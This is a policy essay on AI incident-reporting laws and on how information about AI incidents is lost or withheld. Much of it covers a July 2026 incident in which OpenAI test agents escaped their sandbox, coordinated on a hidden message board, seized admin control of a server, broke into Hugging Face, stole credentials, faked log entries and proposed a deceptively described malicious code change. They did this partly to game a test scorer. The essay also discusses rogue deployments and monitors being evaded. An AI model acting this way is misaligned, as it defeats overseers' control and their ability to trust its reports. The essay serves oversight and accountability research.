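The other four companies can still learn from the final version that an agent can misuse a password and hide the evidence from automated monitoring. But a legislator can no longer see whether such incidents cluster around particular dates, and a company with a similar product has lost a reason to check that product.

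Deleting details also doesn't stop readers using what they already believe to guess the company. If A ran 60% of the agents at the five companies, and incidents were proportional to the number of agents, someone who guessed A would be right 60% of the time even with the last row.

News reports can also undo the anonymity. Hoefer writes that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. That wouldn't meet California's definition, since nobody was hurt and, going by this account, the model wasn't deceiving its developer. But if the annual report mentioned an AI model filing visa applications, anyone who had seen the news would know the model was Anthropic's.

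The stripped entry about A is anonymous but still describes a single event. The law requires the information to be both anonymised and aggregated, and a cautious office will probably take this to mean that it should report only totals. Totals would omit much more than A's anonymity requires, including the facts that the agent used a password and that the monitoring failed.

### Is the secrecy worth it?

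If journalists could request an incident report, the company's lawyer would cut any trade secrets and unfixed security holes from it, but she has less reason to when only a state office will read it. The July draft would have sent reports to the Attorney General, who would also have been the only person able to sue over violations. The final law sends them to a disaster agency, and companies are likely to be more forthcoming with it. However, the Attorney General can still pass incident reports on, and so presumably has access to them.

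Getting a law passed probably also required some secrecy. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The committee's September analysis lists the move from published to confidential internal-use assessments among the concessions to opponents. Anthropic supported SB 53, while two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed it.

The loss of detail mainly affects the public. As CalMatters points out, the annual report may show how far AI models can attack infrastructure or act without human direction, but readers won't learn which models. A hospital choosing an AI agent would want to know which ones. Outside researchers also can't check the office's counts against the incident reports, so a mistake in sorting the reports could go unnoticed for years.

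The candour argument is weaker here than in a voluntary scheme, because companies have to report. It still has some force, since the company judges for itself whether a deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

California keeps incident reports secret, which is supposed to let companies share more detail, so it is hard to see why the form asks for little more than a "short and plain statement". SB 53 lets developers redact the documents they publish if they describe and justify each redaction and keep the original for five years. That clause doesn't cover incident reports sent to the office, but a company hardly needs to redact a statement this short. The office could ask for the model version, the suspected cause and how the company discovered the incident, and still keep all of it out of the annual report.

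### Triage and Newsom's order

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify*, a guide to implementing SB 53 and similar laws, with Scott Singer as lead writer. The guide lists triage of incident information (sorting reports by urgency) among the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. It also advises the state to make sure the government receives "sufficient information on serious incidents". One of the guide's writers has since joined Anthropic, and another now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, so the guide may well carry weight inside the state government.

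With the present form, the office can triage reports only by which part of the definition applies and whether the incident involved internal use. For anything else, such as the number of people at risk or whether the model is still running, the office relies on the company to have included it in the statement. Calling the company would often be the quickest way to get missing details.

The office will probably receive few reports from developers, because few events meet the definition. That could change, as Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, asked for advice on widening the definition to "include a range of loss-of-control incidents". His office gave the example of an attack that summer by OpenAI models on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack had fallen below the reporting threshold.

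The order did not change any reporting duties, but it required the state's Government Operations Agency to recommend changes by 16 November. It also sped up work on a new system of independent verification organisations, which would check AI models for safety risks. By May 2027, the agency must publish its criteria for approving these organisations.

The resulting recommendations include wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout a model's development, and a state power to order an emergency shutdown, according to a summary by Newsom's office, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that they could form the basis of a special legislative session. The 2025 definition remains in force until legislators act.

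A wider definition would bring more incidents into the reporting chain but wouldn't reduce the loss of detail at later stages. The order's list of topics omits the four-item form, the records exemption and the annual report. Its proposal to place verifiers inside the companies might help more, because an outsider with access to the logs could tell the state what the company's summary had left out, if the law allowed it.

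### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Both laws draw heavily on California's.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination that an incident occurred | 72 hours from having facts that support a reasonable belief |
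| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | new office in the Department of Financial Services | emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Mandatory independent audit | no | no | yearly |
| Onward publication | anonymised annual report, from 2027 | incident reports exempt from records requests | annual report, from 2029, and redacted audits |

The starting point of the deadline matters as much as its length. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that Illinois's 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident occurred. A lawyer who had all the facts but took ten days to decide whether there had been an incident would probably have missed the deadline. New York's deadline runs from a determination that an incident occurred, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Since New York's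 and California's laws cover much the same companies, New York will often hear about an incident well before developers have to tell California.

New York's incident reports are due sooner than California's but are not necessarily fuller. Both states' forms have the same four items, according to the insurance publisher IRMI, and a company will know less after three days than after fifteen. New York also collects confidential summaries of internal-use risk every three months. Its incident reports, like California's, are closed to records requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

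Three states could soon hold separate confidential files on the same few companies. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange these files through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. That would help an analyst notice when two reports describe the same flaw.

Sharing wouldn't help with incidents that fall outside all of these laws. Responding to New York's rules, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that open models and AI agents also urgently need independent incident reporting. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models, running on local machines, could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Such an attack wouldn't have to involve a frontier developer, so nobody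 might be required to report it.

Illinois does the most to verify what companies report. Large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor's report must cover the company's compliance, its internal controls, the audit method and any conflicts of interest, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* lists trade secrets, cybersecurity, and public and national security as the permitted grounds for redaction. The developer also sends the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General, and keeps the full report until five years after it stops deploying the model.

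## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026: what each account contained

The attack on Hugging Face that Newsom's office cited has at least five public accounts, so readers can check what each one left out. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. The agents were supposed to stay in a closed environment without open internet access, but they got out. Between 11 and 13 July, without being told to, they broke into Hugging Face's systems and copied credentials, private data and source code. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found evidence that its agents were involved on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended.

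### Five accounts in six weeks

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that a system of autonomous AI agents had run the whole attack, leaving more than 17,000 logged events. The company did not know which model was behind the agents. It suggested, incorrectly, either a commercial model that someone had tricked into misbehaving or an open model without restrictions.

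Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", and said both were taking a hacking test with some safeguards reduced. It gave no dates for the attack.

OpenAI also wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally", which was easy to misread. The activity the team noticed, on 19 July, was agents breaking into OpenAI's own systems. The next day, the team found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already done so, and OpenAI then realised that the two breaches were the same incident, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). Three days earlier, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe.

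AI executives demanded more detail. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date, Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July.

Hugging Face published a 23-page timeline on 27 July, and OpenAI added seven bullet points to its statement the next day. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, compared the two. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, and dated the attack to 9–13 July. OpenAI disclosed that the unnamed model was a research prototype it had never intended to release, and that the agents had used four accounts on four outside services. OpenAI also named the software whose flaw had let the agents out, which Hugging Face had not done.

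On 26 August OpenAI published its 37-page technical report and summarised it in a blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The same day METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a 91-page report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff did the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

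The table compares these accounts. A dash means the fact was not yet public or the account did not include it.

| Fact | Hugging Face, 16 July | OpenAI, 21 July | Hugging Face timeline and OpenAI update, 27–28 July | OpenAI, 26 August | METR, 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | "over a weekend" | – | 9 July | internet access 8 July, break-in 11 July | test runs 7 July, attack 11 July |
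| Models | unknown | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed model | unnamed model is a research prototype | mainly the prototype, plus GPT-5.6 Sol | about 95% prototype, 5% GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Outside accounts | unnamed "public services" | – | four | two described | mostly outside its remit |
| Earlier warning signs | – | – | – | late May, 27 June, 5 July | June and early July, briefly |
| Causes | – | search for test answers | search for test answers | cheating learned in training, impossible tasks, persistence, agents influencing each other | impossible tasks, wish to fool the scorer |
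| Prompt | – | – | – | – | gist only |

The earlier activity in May first became public on 5 August, when OpenAI staff gave a talk at the Black Hat security conference.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found that the main omission from OpenAI's report was the prompt its researchers had given the agents. OpenAI did not respond when Fortune asked about it. In METR's summary of the prompt, the researchers told each agent to use one specified flaw in the target software and warned that any other approach would fail. Forlini also found that OpenAI's report was less technical than Hugging Face's and contained no code.

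In July, OpenAI explained in seven bullet points how all four outside accounts were used. The agents used one as a relay and one for storage, and only read from the other two. The 37-page August report describes the relay and storage accounts but does not mention the other two, so someone who read only that report would undercount the accounts involved.

Even the start date depends on what counts as the incident. In the timeline at the back of OpenAI's report, agents first wrote a file of their own to a shared server on 20 April, while the narrative at the front starts on 8 May. The agents first got unauthorised internet access on 26 May. A form with a single date field would contain one of these dates or one of the July dates, and the reader wouldn't know what the date marked.

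### Warnings that stayed inside OpenAI

The loss of information that probably did the most harm happened before anyone wrote a public account. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board where agents left each other notes. The team also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to agents using the board during a hacking test. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after heavy agent activity crashed the server that hosted the board, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it.

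OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed the hacking tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI's own account, the leaders responsible for detection and response still did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. The agents soon set up a new board, and four days after the restart they broke into Hugging Face.

If those leaders had sent a regulator an honest report on 6 July, it would have described a compromised server but not the agents' cooperation. The regulator could only have learned about the cooperation from someone else at OpenAI.

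OpenAI's two publications of 26 August also differ on how much these signs should have mattered. The technical report says early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the blog post says they "should have". The summary is, unusually, blunter than the original, but Forlini's article quotes the milder wording.

### What METR could pass on

METR had unusually good access. Its team spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, interviewed nine researchers in some depth and received about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning. It found that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 agents joined the attack. OpenAI's report gives no such counts.

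Nobody could have read all the transcripts in six days, since many ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words). METR used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, although that model had taken part in the attack. Its analyses came to well over a thousand pages. From these, METR wrote a private report for OpenAI with more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed 30 of the excerpts in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others.

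METR found that one of the AI summaries did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. The agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, under a harmless-looking description. METR worries that other summaries it couldn't check were similarly too charitable. Such summaries resemble the flattering distortion that Downs expected from officials, but METR found no sign that the model was doing it on purpose.

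METR's account also depended on which transcripts OpenAI selected. At first METR had about 285, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR objected in a draft that the data was incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back and shared 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of them duplicates. METR estimates that it ended up with a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, and it revised its report substantially. An agency that receives one written statement and never replies to it wouldn't have this opportunity to get missing data and revise its account.

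OpenAI set the dates that METR could examine and agreed with METR on the list of seven questions. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information except the general terms of the engagement. In response, METR stated on the first page of its account that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the account notes a removal. A reader can therefore usually tell a redaction from something METR never knew.

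METR took no fee, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credits. It also admits that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions. METR was right to disclose this, but readers can't tell which passages the concern affected.

The investigation was still useful because METR reached a different view of the motive. OpenAI's technical report describes agents trying to steal solutions to a test called ExploitGym. METR found that, within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the answers, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, because they believed it would reject answers obtained by cheating. The scorer made no such check. OpenAI's blog post partly supports METR's view, reporting that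 in many cases agents kept attacking days after they had found the right answer.

The remedy depends on which explanation is right. Hiding the answers better might have stopped the agents if they were after answers. If METR is right, hiding them better would have done little, and OpenAI would have been better off removing the impossible tasks. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board.

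The two reports are also hard to reconcile on whether the agents falsified their own records. METR found faked commands in roughly 7% of the transcripts, all of them small experiments. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements may be true if they refer to different records, but the published text doesn't make clear whether they do. This would matter to an investigator because every later report starts from the logs.

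### Not known, not asked for, or held back

Some information was missing from the July reports because the companies didn't have it yet. Hugging Face couldn't name the model on 16 July because even OpenAI didn't know that its agents were involved. OpenAI found the outside accounts during a review that was still going on when it reported them.

Other omissions result from METR's list of questions, which did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. OpenAI covers the training and the response in its own report, so the public has only the company's word on those subjects. For example, OpenAI claims that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

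OpenAI clearly held some things back. METR marks where it removed figures and details of how the prototype was trained. In its own report, OpenAI calls one of the outside services only "Organization 1", presumably to protect it. Hugging Face also initially withheld a name it must have known. In its first notice, it complained that commercial models had refused to help analyse the attack, but it did not name Anthropic as their maker until the timeline.

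In several cases the public evidence can't decide:

- OpenAI didn't mention the sighting in late May when it made its first statement. The team that saw the message board knew about it, but the people who wrote the statement may not have.
- The exact prompt is missing even though METR asked about prompts. METR marks no redaction in its answer, so it may simply have thought the gist was enough.
- OpenAI may have dropped the two read-only accounts from the August report because they did not contribute to the attack, or because it had changed its mind about them. It gives no reason.
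- OpenAI told METR that rebuilding the server had erased the earlier messages, but wrote in its own report that it had preserved the old server's storage. Perhaps it erased the messages only from the working system. METR saw a single transcript from before the rebuild.

A regulator entitled to see internal documents could probably settle all four in an afternoon.

### What reached the authorities

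State officials said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, so California never required a report (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The incident caused no death, injury or catastrophic damage, so only the clause about a model deceiving its developer could have applied. The agents tried to disguise their cheating, but OpenAI found little evidence that they were trying to fool human reviewers.

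If the threshold had been lower, a report would have been due on 4 August, fifteen days after 20 July. METR was still gathering evidence about the deception in mid-August, so a company that reported on time would have had to assess the deception without that evidence. Since no report was required, the state's first annual summary may not mention the attack.

Arnold and Llerena argued in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (July 2026) that the case showed the need for better information-sharing requirements.

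The research organisation GovAI notes in its September policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, that OpenAI did notify authorities in the European Union. That notification isn't public, so outsiders cannot judge whether it was more or less complete than the August report. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that the White House's plan for overseeing the most powerful models had no process for public incident reporting. The White House didn't let companies photograph the final text at an August meeting, so the companies were relying on memory.

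State attorneys general asked OpenAI for more information, and Alabama issued a subpoena. A subpoena can cover logs, emails and drafts that were not written for regulators. These could contain details missing from every published account, though the public may never see them.

In September OpenAI disclosed six further incidents. Its earlier disclosures had contained hints that Hugging Face was not an isolated case. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that on 20 July, the day before OpenAI's first statement, the company had described a different pre-release model that escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. A week later, one of the seven bullets mentioned "a few accounts accessed as part of other evaluations". GovAI notes that the public has learned of recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures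 by AI companies, their victims and government evaluators.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI wants reporting laws to ensure that authorities hear about such incidents and other developers can learn from them. The July attack is a fair test of GovAI's proposals because it prompted several of them.

1. *Require reports of near misses.* The compromised server of 5 July would probably have qualified. Under New York's 72-hour deadline, a report would have been due around 8 July, three days before the break-in. Under California's 15 days it would have been due on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. But even the faster report would have come from people who didn't know about the message board, and it is hard to imagine an agency halting the tests because of it.

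2. *Include training, evaluation and internal use.* All of the agents' activity took place during training or testing. A law that covered only released products would have missed everything.

3. *Require independent investigations of serious incidents.* METR's work supports this, because it changed the explanation of why the agents attacked. A compulsory investigation could also let somebody other than the developer choose the dates and the questions.

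4. *Make it easier to trace agents.* Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, but it took another week to establish whose they were. An earlier phone call couldn't have prevented the attack, though it might have stopped the agents from breaking further into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. Tracing is difficult when agents use other people's credentials, as these did.

5. *Specify what data developers must keep.* Such a rule would have removed the doubt about the old message board. It might also have helped with the transcripts, which lacked times for individual actions. OpenAI told METR that it couldn't feasibly reconstruct them in the time available.

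6. *Test safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly.* OpenAI's outside lawyers brought in the security firm CrowdStrike, an arrangement that can keep an investigator's findings privileged. OpenAI's report mentions that CrowdStrike helped to validate key findings but doesn't set out what it concluded. Legal protection might bring more of that work into the open. On the other hand, OpenAI published a great deal without any such protection. By then its victim had already made the attack public, so this is weak evidence of what a company would do about an incident that nobody else had noticed.

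7. *Make developers plan fixes, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons.* OpenAI published a detailed plan, which other developers can read. METR's remit excluded checking it.

The third and fifth proposals seem the most valuable here because they would preserve the original record and give an outsider access to it. Lowering the threshold would have done less by itself, since OpenAI's own leaders did not know the most important fact.

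The industry usually objects that wider reporting duties would give regulators more reports than they could handle. Two months before the attack, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, warned in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) against reporting mechanisms that are "too broad to be actionable". The worry is reasonable, because no agency could keep up if every probe by an agent counted as a near miss. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July tests, and when it later reviewed training, it found agents probing forbidden parts of their environment more and more often.

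OpenAI's staff noticed and investigated the events of 27 June and 5 July at the time. A reporting duty that applied when an agent gained administrator control or open internet access without permission would have covered the events of 26 May and 5 July but not ordinary cheating on tests. OpenAI is now drawing up severity levels to decide which agent behaviour its staff must escalate internally, and a regulator could start from those.

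## METR's Frontier Risk Report: company information passed through an outside assessor

Six months before the Hugging Face investigation, METR began a broader assessment of what AI agents could do inside the companies that build them. It covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust.

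Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. Each company also shared non-public information about how its staff used AI agents, how it monitored them and how fast its models were improving. METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and in May METR published a single report on all four companies.

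METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenge tasks among its evidence, so some of what METR knew had never passed through a company's staff. The companies also told METR privately about incidents, and METR included some of these in a public chart, which revealed near misses that no law required anyone to report.

METR was frank about the filters, and wrote that it had not designed the pilot "to provide robust accountability".

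### Leaving without anyone knowing

A company could withdraw at any time before approving the release of any non-public information, and METR would not announce the withdrawal. The private reports came before the approvals, so a company could presumably read METR's findings and then withdraw.

Suppose five companies join such an exercise, and the assessor tests how much misbehaviour each company's monitoring catches. The results are 90%, 85%, 80%, 75% and 30%. The fifth company reads its private report and withdraws. The public report now gives an average of 82.5% instead of 72%, and can accurately state that every participant caught at least three quarters of the misbehaviour. A reader who takes that as a finding about the industry will be badly wrong and will have no way to tell from the report.

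If agents at the remaining companies could start a small rogue deployment, as METR concluded, that stays true whichever companies left. The reassuring half of METR's conclusion is weaker, because a single absent company with poor safeguards could make it false for the industry as a whole, though it still holds for the four named companies.

Secrecy about withdrawals can also cast suspicion on companies that never took part. METR lists Amazon among the companies it has worked with to pilot "frontier risk assessments", but Amazon isn't in the May report. The listing could easily refer to a different project, but a reader can't rule out that Amazon withdrew.

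METR's staff were unlikely to disclose confidential information by accident. The confidentiality practice that METR described in February 2026 sorts information into six levels of sensitivity. Only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and everyone else hears an animal codename such as "playful-panda". The guidance also warns staff against confirming that METR *lacks* access to something, because a listener could work out the rest by elimination.

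The option to leave may have shaped the report even if nobody used it. METR wrote that its need for good relations with the companies affected the pilot's design and smaller decisions, including how readily it objected to redactions.

### Redactions without a mark

The companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. In its Hugging Face report, by contrast, METR marked what it had removed.

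A passage with no note of an omission may still be missing details, though readers can infer that METR didn't think they were important to its conclusions. METR acknowledged that the published report leaves out several interesting details that supported its main claims, without marking where. The public evidence therefore probably looks somewhat weaker than the evidence METR saw.

What METR counts as relevant also depends on the question it is asking. For example, an insurer or a regulator might want to know how long a company's staff take to answer a security alert at night, even though this might make no difference to a finding about rogue deployments in general.

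Anonymising can hide a connection between two facts. For example, a report might describe one unnamed company whose agents have very broad permissions and one unnamed company whose monitoring is patchy. The danger is much greater if they are the same company, but with four companies and no other clues, the reader can only put the chance of that at one in four.

### Missing criticisms and comparisons

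METR sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its core assessment. This seems like ordinary editorial caution, but METR doesn't mention applying the same test to flattering claims, so readers shouldn't treat the absence of criticism as praise.

Dropping weak claims one at a time can also discard a strong conclusion. Suppose an assessor has five separate suspicions about a company, each 60% likely to be right and too weak to publish on its own. If they are independent, the chance that at least one is right is about 99% (1 − 0.4⁵), and on average three are right. A sentence such as "we had several concerns that we could not confirm" would preserve most of that information without accusing the company of anything specific.

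METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. For example, it found that real monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour but were "of variable quality", which could mean three good systems and one bad one, or four that were each good in places. A regulator with enough staff to inspect only one company would need to know which of these was the case.

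Anthropic was a partial exception, since it had let a METR researcher spend three weeks testing its monitoring in a separate project. The researcher found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. A reader of the May report could conclude that Anthropic's monitoring was worse than its rivals', even though nobody had published a similar test of theirs. (METR and Redwood Research did one at OpenAI later in the year.) Closer testing will usually make a company look worse, which gives other companies a reason to prefer anonymous reporting.

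### What the pilot gained

In exchange, METR got more editorial independence and more direct access to non-public information than in its earlier work with developers. The companies had no right to approve the industry report. METR sent them a draft for notice a week before publication and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

A company could therefore remove facts about itself but couldn't rewrite METR's verdict. Readers could only partly check that verdict, but they were still better off than if companies could veto reports, since they would then have to wonder whether they were seeing only the reports companies liked.

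The pilot also assessed companies instead of individual models, and METR designed it to be repeated at intervals, regardless of model releases. It could therefore cover models that only a company's own staff used. California's summaries of internal use also cover such models, but the companies write those summaries themselves.

Unlike the mediator in the economic model described earlier, METR doesn't scramble anything. Whatever METR gained came from making participation less risky for the companies, and we can't know how many of the four would have joined on stricter terms.

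### Checking evidence that the public cannot see

METR's reviews of Anthropic's own risk reports show in more detail what an assessor can add. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Its main evidence was a survey that asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of them believed it could.

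METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes how the answers became that sentence. Five people initially gave a more worrying answer, and Anthropic followed up with them to clarify. Anthropic told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question.

| | Unlikely (below 50%) | Likely or already possible | No direct answer |
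|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| After Anthropic's follow-up | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| As Anthropic's summary implied | 16 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic had already published the first row's information in its documentation for the model. The missing answer in the second row became public only because METR could ask questions and publish what it learned.

METR also saw the questionnaire. Its most reassuring answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so later readers could not tell an employee who thought the chance was 1% from one who thought it was 45%. The survey's title and wording also made its purpose plain, and Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR thought these features might have nudged staff towards saying the model was less capable.

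Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to support that conclusion and relied heavily on outside evidence, such as its own tests and months of use without credible reports of the model automating any scientific field. A summary that recorded only METR's agreement would have left out its judgment of Anthropic's evidence, which was the most useful part of the review.

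METR published two versions. The updated one assumes that Anthropic will correct its wording, so METR moved its objection about the miscount from the main assessment to an appendix. METR advises people to read the original. That is good advice, because someone who read only the updated main assessment could miss that Anthropic's wording had needed correcting.

The review came out on 8 May, nine weeks after Anthropic shared its supporting material on 6 March. By then Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

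An assessor can also judge whether a redaction is fair. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR read an unredacted account of the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developer's work or otherwise help to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic removed five passages from the public version. METR asked what kind of material Anthropic had cut, whether its stated reasons were right, whether the cuts balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether any of the cuts affected METR's disagreements with the report.

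It found the redactions broadly reasonable. One passage that Anthropic had labelled as intellectual property was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and part of one passage could have been published with little harm. The public can't check these judgements, but can learn much more from them than from a redaction accompanied only by the company's explanation.

The same review contains details from private correspondence that Anthropic's report lacked. For instance, an automated scan for incentives to seek power had failed to run on 4% of the model's training tasks. Anthropic also told METR that one of its tests of covert behaviour had methodological problems, and that the model was probably less capable of such behaviour than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected errors.

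METR dropped some of its objections for reasons readers can't examine. For example, it had wanted more analysis of why the model refused less often to help with AI safety research, but withdrew the point after Anthropic privately explained the cause. METR told readers that an explanation existed but not what it was, so they have to trust METR here, though they at least know they are doing so.

Anthropic could have vetoed both reviews, but it let METR say publicly throughout that they were under way, so people would have noticed if one had never appeared. In that respect, the veto power was less harmful than a silent exit, which no one would notice.

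### Did regulators get the private reports?

Neither METR nor the companies have reported giving the four private reports to a regulator. In the process METR describes, information goes from the companies to METR, back to the companies, and then to the public.

In its plans for 2026, METR (2025) already expected its work on risk assessment to feed into "government risk tracking" as well as the companies' own decisions. METR also works with the UK's AI Security Institute, gives technical help to the European AI Office and belongs to California's cybersecurity task force. Information could reach governments through these relationships, but getting METR's advice on testing doesn't give an agency access to Google's confidential file.

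METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on 30 September 2026, covering the Hugging Face attack and patterns across the industry. A regulator that wanted the detail behind the May report would probably have to ask each of the four companies for its own version, and METR may be the only organisation that has read all four versions.

### August to October 2026

METR had tentatively planned to repeat the industry-wide process in late 2026. Instead, from August to October, it looked closely at Anthropic and at how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on this work and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free computing tokens.

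METR's Frontier Risk Report estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The rules on redaction became clearer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. It also included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much more was missing by November, but readers had a list of it, whereas in the spring they often couldn't tell that anything was missing.

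The unredacted evidence was mainly a benchmark index, on which METR put the speed-up at 1.9 times. Including other developers' models lowered that to 1.4. An outsider with only these figures could reasonably settle on a lower estimate than METR did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR to be hinting at a stronger case behind the redactions. That may be right, but METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

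METR's access also showed how much Anthropic's cautious public wording left out. Anthropic's public report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and added that the company might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. Although the public statement was accurate, a reader could have taken it to mean a factor of 1.3.

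The difference mattered because Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought these models had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

The veto was being phased out by then. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was still subject to one in October, though Anthropic redacted nothing and the reviewers expected different terms in future. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The six evaluators can publish their conclusions without a company veto (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic can still require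 them to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

A month earlier, Gyges (2026) had answered the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* with a flat no, arguing that METR had too few staff, too many social ties to the company, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. The point about authority is hard to dispute, and METR's own account of the pilot supports it. But in the November report, METR contradicted the impression Anthropic had given in August and told readers how much evidence the company had cut, which doesn't read like the work of a captured assessor.

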